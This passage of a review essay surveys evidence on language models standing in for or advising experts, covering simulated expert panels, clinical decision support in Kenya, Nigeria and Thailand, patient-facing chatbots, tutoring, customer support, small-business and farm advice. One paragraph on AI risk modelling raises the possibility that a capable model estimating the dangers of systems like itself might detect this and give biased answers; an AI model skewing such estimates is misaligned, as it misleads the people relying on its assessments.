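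Agreement alone is weak evidence that a simulated panel is right. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave groups of simulated people the same starting answers to a logic puzzle that members of 100 human groups had. In the two fairest comparisons, the simulated groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their agreement didn't track their accuracy. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi studies?* put a pathology panel's 180 questions to older models. The models reached consensus on more questions than the pathologists had at every temperature tried.

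### Simulated security analysts

Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, reached a much less favourable conclusion than Lorenz and Fritz. They surveyed six people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. They asked how much the centres used AI, what they had automated and what difficulties they had met. Six language models then answered for six personas that matched the respondents' jobs, sectors and other details, ten times each.

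The models' answers had little in common with those of the six professionals. The professionals often disagreed, whereas the simulated experts tended towards moderate answers that resembled general best practice, whatever their persona. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend using simulated respondents to try out a questionnaire or generate hypotheses, but not to replace experts.

There were only six respondents, and they disagreed so much that there was no clear pattern for a model to match. The models were also old or small. The newest included GPT-4o, and one Llama model had only 3 billion parameters. The prompts contained no example answers and didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. A current model with a better prompt might do better.

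But two other parts of the study drew on more people. The first used the models to attempt to reproduce the results of a published survey of 20 practitioners. Each model gave nearly the same percentages every time, and the overall pattern looked similar to the real one, but most models gave far too much weight to rare answers. The second did the same with the yearly surveys of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, from 2017 to 2025 (except 2020). The practitioners' answers changed over the years, but the models' answers hardly followed those changes. The models did no better on surveys from before their training ended than on later ones.

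Both sets of results can be right because the tasks are different. Lorenz and Fritz supplied evidence and asked for a quantity that the evidence helps determine, whereas Giarimpampa and colleagues asked what particular people do at work and what they think of it. A human expert couldn't tell from a persona such as "security manager at a hospital, eight years' experience" whether that hospital has automated its alerts, and would also have to guess. The estimates in Lorenz and Fritz's study became useless when they hid the names, and the simulated analysts lacked similar identifying information from the start.

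An estimate mainly needs the average answer, but a survey also needs the spread. Suppose three analysts say that their centre has automated everything and three say it has automated nothing. Six simulated analysts who all answer "about half" would get the average right but describe none of the six centres. Lorenz and Fritz likewise found that averages were more trustworthy than the spread around them.

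### Panels of people and models

A model can also join a small human panel. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) tested this at Google Research with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six senior sleep specialists and the model separately rated 20 statements about treating chronic insomnia. On 19 of them, the model's rating fell on the same side as those of most of the specialists. The exception concerned a newer class of sleeping pill, which the model endorsed without reservation. The specialists were more cautious because long-term data were limited.

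The specialists often drew on their own experience or on what was practical for a patient, while the model relied mainly on published evidence and general conditions and never gave reasons of either kind. In a later study of strength training, it disagreed with six senior experts on 4 of 159 topics, including whether beginners should lift until they can't complete another repetition. The literature supported its advice on these four, but the advice overlooked practical matters such as safety. Junior practitioners matched the senior experts' ratings only 65% of the time, so on this rough comparison the model was the better substitute for the senior experts.

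This evidence has several weaknesses. One facilitator chose the model's sources, wrote its prompts and judged whether its answers agreed with the experts'. Speed and Metwally also compared the model with six published expert consensus documents, but they give the result as 95% of 40 statements in one place and 84% of 32 in another. And they ran no panel without the model, so the study can't show that adding it improved the experts' conclusions.

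An organisation that uses a model alongside human experts should collect the experts' first estimates before showing them the model's, because a confidently stated figure could pull their estimates towards it. The model's estimate can then go into the anonymous summary with the rest. A small panel can also divide the work with the model, which gathers the published evidence while the experts say where practice differs from it.

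In 2026, 22 experts at a workshop discussed using simulated panels to estimate the risks of AI itself. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that some participants worried about the lack of evidence that such panels are valid, but that there was also strong interest in testing them because so few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. Several of the report's authors work at SaferAI, the organisation that led the ransomware study.

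Jackson and colleagues raise two further problems. The first is circularity, since an AI model would be estimating the dangers of systems much like itself, and a capable enough model might detect this and give biased answers. Circularity matters far less for a question about ice sheets. The second is legitimacy, since policymakers may trust a human panel more even when a model forecasts just as well. Jackson and colleagues recommend more validation, and methods that combine automated estimates with human oversight.

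### Pilot, supplement or decision

Simulated panels are already good enough for pilot testing. The reasoning generated for all five GPT-5.1 personas included a note that the ransom question was unclear. For about $11, an analyst could have run the questions through a simulated panel first and fixed the wording before nine experts spent hours on them. Researchers surveying practitioners can also use simulated respondents to find confusing questions, as long as nobody reports the simulated answers as data.

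A simulated panel can supplement human experts by filling in the rest of a long list of estimates after they have answered some of it. The experts should prioritize counts, distant forecasts and questions on which different base models disagree. They should also answer a random sample of the remaining questions, to check the panel's estimates on those that no person will answer. The analyst can correct the panel's ranges using questions whose answers are known. If the ranges contain the true answer to these questions only 60% of the time, the analyst can calculate how much to widen them to reach 90%, then widen the ranges on the real questions by the same factor.

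A decision should rest on a simulated panel alone only if the panel has done well on similar questions with known answers and the evidence includes whatever an expert would want to know. It also matters whether the remaining disagreement would change the decision. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different totals and still rank countermeasures in the same order. A company choosing between two security measures could act on such a ranking, even if one base model estimates 27 attackers and another 175. But if a regulator would ban a product at 100 attackers, the two estimates lead to opposite decisions, and the regulator should convene a human panel.

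## Giving specialist advice to health workers and patients

A health worker treating a sick child needs advice within minutes and often has nobody to ask. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) estimate that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. A language model can answer a health worker's question immediately for a few cents. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the answers are, what the health worker decides after reading them, and whether the patient ends up healthier, but few studies measure all three.

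The accuracy of the advice is the easiest to study because testing it requires no patients. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and compared five language models' answers with those of local clinicians. On a sample of the questions, expert raters gave all five models' answers higher scores than the clinicians' answers.

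But access to a good model doesn't necessarily help people perform better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression, but nobody tested these explanations.

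A trial in Pakistan had a very different result. According to LUMS, the university in Lahore whose researchers ran it, 58 physicians averaged 71% with GPT-4o and 43% without. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* explains that these physicians had all been trained to use language models. That training may account for some of the gain, and they also had more room to improve. Both trials used written cases, in which somebody has already examined the patient and recorded what matters.

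### A safety net in Nairobi

The largest test in working clinics took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic patient records.

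The officer never has to ask for advice. Whenever she finishes typing in one of five fields (the complaint, her notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines), the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, with a summary of local guidelines and some worked examples. The reply has a colour:

- **Green** means no concerns, and she sees only a tick.
- **Yellow** means moderate concerns, and she can open the message or ignore it.
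- **Red** means a possible danger to the patient. She has to acknowledge the message before she can go on, but she may leave her decision as it was.

An earlier version gave advice only when an officer pressed a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda also tried checking the record when a patient left for the pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The threshold for red also needed adjusting, because early versions raised the alarm over more missing details of the patient's history than anyone could have acted on.

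In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The study covered almost 40,000 visits, and 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that officers with the tool made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits, compared with 35% for the others, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%.

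Diagnostic errors were more common in visits that ended with more serious alerts, but a green tick did not rule them out. Physicians found an error in 46% of the visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with yellow and 21% of those that ended with green.

At first, officers mostly carried on as before. The software also ran silently for officers without access, so Penda could compare how often visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. In the opening weeks, 35 to 40% did in both groups. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers, and told each officer how she ranked against the others. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Treatment errors had fallen by only 4% in the first month, which could be chance, so most of the benefit seems to have needed the coaching as well as the software.

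The officers also made fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. But the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

Korom and colleagues found no clear effect on patients' health. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Their answers may also be a poor measure of good care, because people seem to judge a visit partly by whether they got the medicine they wanted. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%).

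OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The model had no extra training on Penda's experts, so the result is only indirect evidence about models that imitate experts.

### The trial that measured health

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial to test how AI Consult affected patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

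Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the split between the two groups varied widely from clinic to clinic. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585.

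The tool may have prevented as many as 13 failures per 1,000 patients, or caused one. With groups of this size and a failure rate of 2%, a trial can reliably detect a fall only if the rate drops to about 1.25%, or somewhat lower when patients share the same officers. Simulations based on the results suggested that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

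The results of such a trial can hide rare successes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she says. The tool may have mattered enormously to that family, but one such case hardly changes a failure rate based on thousands of cases of cough and fever.

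The officers' records did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, the diagnosis and the treatment plan each had about 70% higher odds of being judged appropriate when the officer had used the tool. More specific measures mostly showed no difference, including correct use of antibiotics in feverish patients and detection of high blood pressure and malnutrition. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15.

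An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their choice was justified only 28% of the time. Unlike the earlier study, this trial added no incentives to use the tool. This is closer to ordinary clinic use but may have reduced the tool's effect.

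### Two doctors' views of the same advice

In both Penda studies, reviewers judged the officers' decisions from written records, which the tool had helped to shape. A reviewer can't see a symptom the officer never asked about, and a fuller note may look like better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Nigeria designed to avoid this problem.

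It took place at two clinics in the city of Kano, with 660 patients and 21 health workers. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined each patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker revised it. A physician then examined the same patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and later rated both versions of the worker's plan without knowing which was which.

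The workers took the advice seriously. They changed the prescription for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%, and they said that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. The physicians who had seen the patients mostly disagreed:

| Who rated the plans | Plans with an error before the advice | Change after the advice, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
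| On-site physicians, 450 patients | 64% | −0.9 |
| On-site physicians, 59 selected patients | 93% | −3.6 |
| Academic physicians reading the notes of the same 59 | 63% | −15.8 |

Only the last change is too large to attribute to chance. Abaluck and colleagues attribute it mainly to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academic physicians had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. But the on-site physicians had met the patients, and may have doubted that the extra treatment would work for them or address the problem they came in with.

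Laboratory tests gave a standard independent of both groups. After the advice, workers dropped some malaria tests, nearly all of which would have been negative. They also ordered 27 more tests for anaemia, which found one case, and 15 more for urinary infections, which also found one. In one case, the model told a worker to confirm a positive malaria test before treating. The worker instead removed the test and kept the malaria drug, and the patient did have malaria.

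The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient on average. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have taken it further away. The workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of the ones they followed brought the plan closer. Their own judgment therefore did little to separate good advice from bad. (In another experiment, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), even licensed physicians had trouble with this.)

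One explanation is that the workers had recorded too little information for the model. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's description of each patient together with the worker's plan. The suggestions about tests improved, but the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that pointed away from the physician's plan, so better notes would have solved only a small part of the problem.

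This study couldn't measure patients' health, since a physician treated everyone. It also compared each worker's plan with the same worker's revised plan, but such tools may help more by letting workers treat people who would otherwise have to travel. A trial in rural Lesotho suggests this, though its software followed a fixed treatment algorithm rather than using a language model. In *Community health worker-led versus facility-based type 2 diabetes care in rural Lesotho*, trained community workers provided the first diabetes drugs themselves. More of their patients started and stayed in care than with treatment at a health facility. Their blood sugar also tended to be lower, but the trial was too small to confirm that effect.

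EVAH's *Research Projects* lists forthcoming evaluations of AI advice to frontline workers in 11 countries in Africa and Asia, including a randomised trial in two Indian states.

### Reading eye photographs in Thailand

Advice based on a photograph depends less on how well a health worker questions and describes the patient. Diabetes can damage the retina long before a person notices, and a specialist can see the damage in a photograph of the back of the eye. Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Half the ophthalmologists work in Bangkok, while most of the patients live at least 100 km from a provincial hospital.

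Since 2013, a national programme has offered free screening for diabetic retinopathy. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* describes how staff take one photograph of each eye without using drops to widen the pupil, and how trained graders in each region decide who needs to see an ophthalmologist.

Google trained a neural network to do the graders' job. Its developers used photographs graded by ophthalmologists and merged any conflicting grades, so this is a much purer case of imitation than AI Consult. For a test on past photographs from the Thai programme, a panel of retina specialists determined which patients needed a referral. The network caught 97% of those patients, while the regional graders caught 74%. It wrongly flagged 4% of the other patients, and the graders wrongly flagged 2%.

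The photographs in that comparison were all clear enough to grade, but clinics can't always get such clear ones. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists cameras in the programme with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels, and many screening rooms are too bright for good pictures without eye drops.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use Google's system at 11 Thai clinics. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as unreadable. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong in the photograph. Slow internet connections held up the queue. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study, for fear that an unnecessary referral would mean a day's travel.

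It isn't obvious what to do with patients whose photographs are unreadable. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 such people in a programme with human graders. At their next screening, 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had some, and 28% again had unreadable photographs. If a clinic refers all such patients, it will send about six people without retinopathy for each one with visible disease. Sending them all home would miss the visible cases and perhaps others among those whose photographs were unreadable again. Retaking the photograph in a darker room would be cheaper than either policy.

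In a later, more successful field study, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) used the system to screen 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, with results available during the visit. It detected 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for individual retina specialists who looked at the same images. Their false alarm rates were almost the same. The model was therefore more sensitive than a single specialist of the kind it had learned from, at least when judged against the diagnoses of a panel of those specialists.

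The study referred 2,412 patients, nearly a third, some because of poor eyesight or unreadable images. Referral helps only the patients who then go to the specialist. In a trial in Rwanda, Mathenge and colleagues (2022) told one group of patients immediately that the model had found a reason for referral, while the other group heard from a human grader several days later. In the first group, 51.5% went to the specialist, compared with 39.6% in the second. Getting the result immediately changed what patients did, an effect most studies of diagnostic models cannot show, but almost half of the first group still did not go.

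If a model detected 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, as the Thai system did, and 51.5% of referred patients attended, as in Rwanda, such a patient would have a 47% chance of reaching a specialist (0.914 × 0.515). A perfect model would increase that chance only to 51.5%. Raising attendance to 75%, for example by paying bus fares, would increase it to 69% with the existing model. None of these studies measured how many people kept their sight.

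### Scans by people who can't read them

An eye camera is fairly easy to use, but an ultrasound scan normally takes skill to perform as well as to interpret, because the sonographer has to find the right view before measuring anything. The World Health Organization recommends a scan before 24 weeks of pregnancy. Knowing the age of the fetus affects decisions about the timing of birth and about treatments such as low-dose aspirin, which women at risk of pre-eclampsia should start before 20 weeks. But *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* notes that rural clinics often lack working equipment, reliable electricity or trained staff.

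In *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment*, the operator moves an ultrasound probe over the woman's belly in six fixed sweeps, three vertical and three horizontal, without looking for a particular view. A model on a mobile phone interprets the recording without an internet connection. It also scores the quality of each sweep, so the operator can repeat a poor one while the woman is still there. Operators with no background in ultrasound had eight hours of training.

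The researchers trained the model only on sweeps by professional sonographers in Zambia and the United States, then tested it on sweeps by midwives as well. Its estimates of the fetus's age were about 1.4 days closer to the truth than estimates from a sonographer's standard measurements at the same visit. They were no worse than the standard estimates when novices did the sweeps. Given one fetus that was head down and one that wasn't, the model could tell which was which about 98% of the time.

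A model trained on sonographers' work could date a pregnancy more accurately than their measurements could because the dates used to train it came from earlier in the pregnancy. Fetuses of the same age differ less in size early on, so the first scan gives a more reliable date. The model had to estimate that date from later scans, when a sonographer's measurements are less informative.

So far this evidence shows how accurate the system is, but not whether midwives made better decisions or more babies survived. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* describes a larger planned test in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, which will also measure accuracy. The case for using such a system before anyone has measured survival is strongest where patients would otherwise get no scan.

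### Patients who ask for themselves

A patient who asks a chatbot directly has to decide which symptoms to mention and what to do with the answer, tasks a health worker would otherwise handle. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well ordinary people manage this. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person in each scenario ought to consider.

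The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, each imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios. Some talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search. Everyone then chose how to respond and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| At least one relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
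|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop, from about 95% to about 69%, happened largely because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the missing symptoms never came up. The participants had the whole scenario in front of them but didn't know which symptoms mattered. Some also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model towards a narrow answer.

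The second drop was larger. In roughly half of the conversations where the model named a relevant condition, the participant's final answer didn't include one. Choosing was difficult because the models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants named an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, barely better than if they had chosen from the model's suggestions at random.

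The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

People with a chatbot did worse at naming a relevant condition than the comparison group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The groups were about equal in choosing what to do, with 43% of all participants choosing correctly. The models on their own chose correctly only 56% of the time, so communication wasn't the only problem here. Nobody's health was at stake, and a person in real pain might panic or might describe the symptoms more fully.

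Today's models have far more medical knowledge than those tested in the 2024 experiment, but that knowledge could have prevented little of the loss, because the older models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario. A newer model might reduce the loss by questioning the patient as a doctor does and ending with one clear instruction. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether better scores on medical tests will lead to better results with real users.

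A developer can't find this out by using simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time. Their results also varied too little, as with the simulated security analysts. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did. The scenarios in which they failed to name a relevant condition were unrelated to those in which people failed. Testing with real people need not be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total.

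## Giving expert advice to tutors, support staff, businesses and farmers

The results of advice are often easier to measure in teaching and business than in medicine, because a pupil passes or fails a quiz and a shop records its earnings. Trials in these fields can therefore show fairly directly who gained from a model's advice and who lost. The models vary widely in how much expert judgment went into them. Some learned from people who are good at the job, while others are general chatbots with a few instructions.

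### Advice for tutors

Tutor CoPilot, the assistant developed from the think-aloud work with experienced maths teachers, offers those teachers' strategies to novice tutors during live lessons. When a child makes a mistake in a text chat, the tutor can press a button to see three possible replies. She can edit one, ask for others, choose from seven more strategies or ignore the tool. The child sees only what the tutor sends.

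Wang and colleagues tested it in the spring of 2024 with an American tutoring company and a school district in the South. They registered their plan in advance and gave a random half of the tutors the tool. The full paper of November 2025 covers 783 tutors, 1,013 pupils and 4,136 sessions. (An abstract that Wang and colleagues posted in October 2026 still gives 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, but 900 is the number of tutors first assigned to the trial, and some of them never taught a pupil in it.)

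Pupils have to pass a short quiz on each lesson before moving on to the next. They passed in 62% of sessions with tutors who didn't have the tool and 66% of sessions with tutors who did. Among the lowest-rated third of tutors, the tool raised the pass rate from 56% to 65%, level with that of the best tutors without it. These figures include sessions in which tutors had the tool but didn't use it. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it raised the pass rate by 14 points, which implies that tutors used it in a little under a third of sessions.

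Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their reasoning about 10% more often, and they gave empty praise less often. Some complained that they had to simplify suggestions that were "too smart" for the child's grade. The tool costs about $20 per tutor a year, whereas a coaching programme costs at least $4,800 per teacher.

A serious weakness of the trial is that its main outcome changed. Wang and colleagues had preregistered the year-end maths test, but they used the quizzes instead because pupils kept switching between tutors with and without the tool. They found no significant gain on the year-end test, and estimate that a full year with the tool might add 0.024 standard deviations, a very small gain. More pupils passed the day's quiz, but it's unclear whether they knew more maths at the end of the year.

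*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the maths website Eedi, reversed the roles by having a model that Google had fine-tuned for teaching write the messages. Expert tutors still had to read every message and revise it until they would have been happy to send it themselves. The trial involved 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Pupils who got these messages solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who chatted with human tutors alone.

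Help for teachers can also harm their students. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomised trial in which students felt less motivated to learn if their teachers had an AI assistant. The students of weaker teachers suffered most and also scored lower on their final exams, which is the reverse of the Tutor CoPilot result. The difference might arise because a tutor choosing among three replies still has to think about the child's mistake, while a teacher who accepts a finished lesson plan may not think about it much, but neither trial tested this.

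### Students who talk to the model themselves

Most AI tutors leave out the human tutor, and the trials reported in 2026 found everything from a large gain to a large loss.

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial by Google and Fab AI with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the 48 classrooms used Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons, in a mode that guides students instead of giving answers. The teacher explained the goal, pairs of students worked through the material with Gemini, and the class discussed it afterwards. Scores in the Gemini classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classrooms, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The estimate has a wide range of uncertainty, from 0.03 to 0.49.

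Stronger students gained more. The effect grew by about 0.2 for each standard deviation of earlier ability, so a student one standard deviation above average gained roughly 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. A school that wants to help its weakest students would need other support as well.

A similar idea helped students much less in Tennessee. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years while students in some grades used the practice website Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their remedial maths sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict for the same practice without the AI. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a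 mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and the rest were mostly one-word answers and clicks on suggested prompts. Students used the tutor so little that these results are weak evidence of how good it is.

The loss came from a trial at the University of Maryland. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that the provost asked for the trial before giving an AI assistant to all 40,000 students. Of 30 instructors, 15 chosen at random added it to their courses. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant where sections of the same course could be compared. Across all courses they were 0.29 lower, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students with the assistant also took part less in online course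 activities, and those whose parents hadn't been to college lost more than twice as much as the others.

But only about 15% of the students with access used the assistant, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* If the whole loss of 0.29 standard deviations came from them, they must have lost about 1.9 standard deviations on average, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, which isn't believable. Either offering the tool changed how whole classes studied, or the two small groups of instructors differed, perhaps in how strictly they graded. Bartanen also objects to calling the assistant a tutor, since only two instructors had it set to guide students instead of answering them at the end of the term. The trial is a good reason not to expect much from adding a chatbot to a course website, but it's weak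 evidence that AI tutoring does harm.

In a larger university trial, instructors decided which AI tools to build. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) gave technical support to instructors of applied science and mathematics courses with 7,200 students. Some instructors made coaches that answer a question with another question, and others made simulated customers or companies for students to interview. Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59.

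In this trial and the one in Sierra Leone, someone who knew the class decided what students would do with the model. This is also expert judgment, though it went into the lesson plan rather than the model's training. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' designs for the gain. They may be right, but the trial can't establish this because it compared the designs with ordinary teaching rather than with a ready-made chatbot.

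### Support staff

Customer support is the clearest case of a model learning from skilled workers and passing on what they do. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat. Over time, the agents received an assistant that had learned from past support conversations and suggested replies as they worked. It raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average. In the 2023 version of the paper, the average gain was 14%, and the gain for novices and low-skilled agents was 34%. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

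We would expect this pattern if the model had learned the best agents' habits, since novices had the most to learn from those habits and the best agents already had them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation suggestive. The agents also seem to have learned from the suggestions. When the software failed unexpectedly, they still resolved more problems per hour than they had before they started using it.

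The best agents followed the suggestions more and more over time, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that this could weaken later versions of the model. If the best agents mostly send what the model suggests, their new conversations contain little that it couldn't already suggest. When a product develops a new fault, somebody has to work out the answer before the model can learn it. It would make sense to let a few of the best agents work without the assistant and to train the next model mainly on their conversations.

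At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, the best agents more clearly did worse with an AI assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave a random group of agents an assistant, trained partly on past service chats, that identified the customer's problem and proposed a solution. On average, agents worked faster and customers gave them better ratings. But customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before, so a company that looked only at ratings would have thought the assistant was solving more problems.

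The agents with the lowest ratings before the experiment improved most. Those in the top fifth received lower ratings than before, and more of their customers came back. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and the top agents who used the assistant spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly in the later stages of the chat. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted a way of working that had served these agents well. If so, a more accurate model might not fix the problem.

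### Small businesses in Kenya

Weaker workers gained most in both support studies, but weaker business owners in Kenya did worse with AI advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a field experiment by Otis, Clarke and colleagues with 640 entrepreneurs. A randomly chosen half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for business advice over WhatsApp, and the others got a standard business guide. The assistant was a general model, not trained on the judgment of people who advise Kenyan shops.

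On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger than the evidence for either figure.

Otis and colleagues found that struggling owners and other owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but put different parts of it into practice. An early draft had suggested that struggling owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems, but the published paper drops this explanation.

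Choosing from a list of sensible suggestions takes much of the judgment that the owner wanted help with. If the assistant suggests cutting prices by 10%, a trader who buys an item for 50 shillings and sells it for 100 would make 40 shillings per sale instead of 50, so she would need 25% more sales to earn the same. A trader who buys it for 80 would make 10 shillings instead of 20 and would need twice as many sales. The advice may be good for the first trader and ruinous for the second. The prices at the shop across the road also affect whether extra customers would come, and the assistant can't know them unless the owner thinks to mention them. An owner who already runs her business well probably knows her margins and her neighbours' prices, and will skip the suggestion if it doesn't fit.

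A human mentor who visited the shop would do some of this choosing for her. An assistant could do a little of it by asking about costs and competitors before recommending anything, and by recommending one thing at a time.

### Farm advice

Farmers in poorer countries have long relied on extension officers, advisers who visit farms or hold meetings in the village. There are too few of them, so an AI adviser that speaks the local language is an obvious thing to try. *Farmer.Chat* (2024) describes one such system. When a farmer asks a question, the software finds relevant passages in advisory documents, crop tables and videos, and a language model uses them to write an answer. The system therefore draws on what farm experts have written down or said on camera, but doesn't capture the mostly tacit knowledge an extension officer uses to assess a particular field.

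Trials are under way, but the results will take a while. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* registers a trial of Farmer.Chat in 600 Kenyan villages, which runs until March 2027. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) describes another, due to end in January 2028, in which both extension agents and farmers can use the app. A trial in 240 maize-growing villages in Nigeria, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, gives the tool to every farmer in the study, so it can compare ways of presenting the advice but cannot compare farmers who get advice with farmers who don't.

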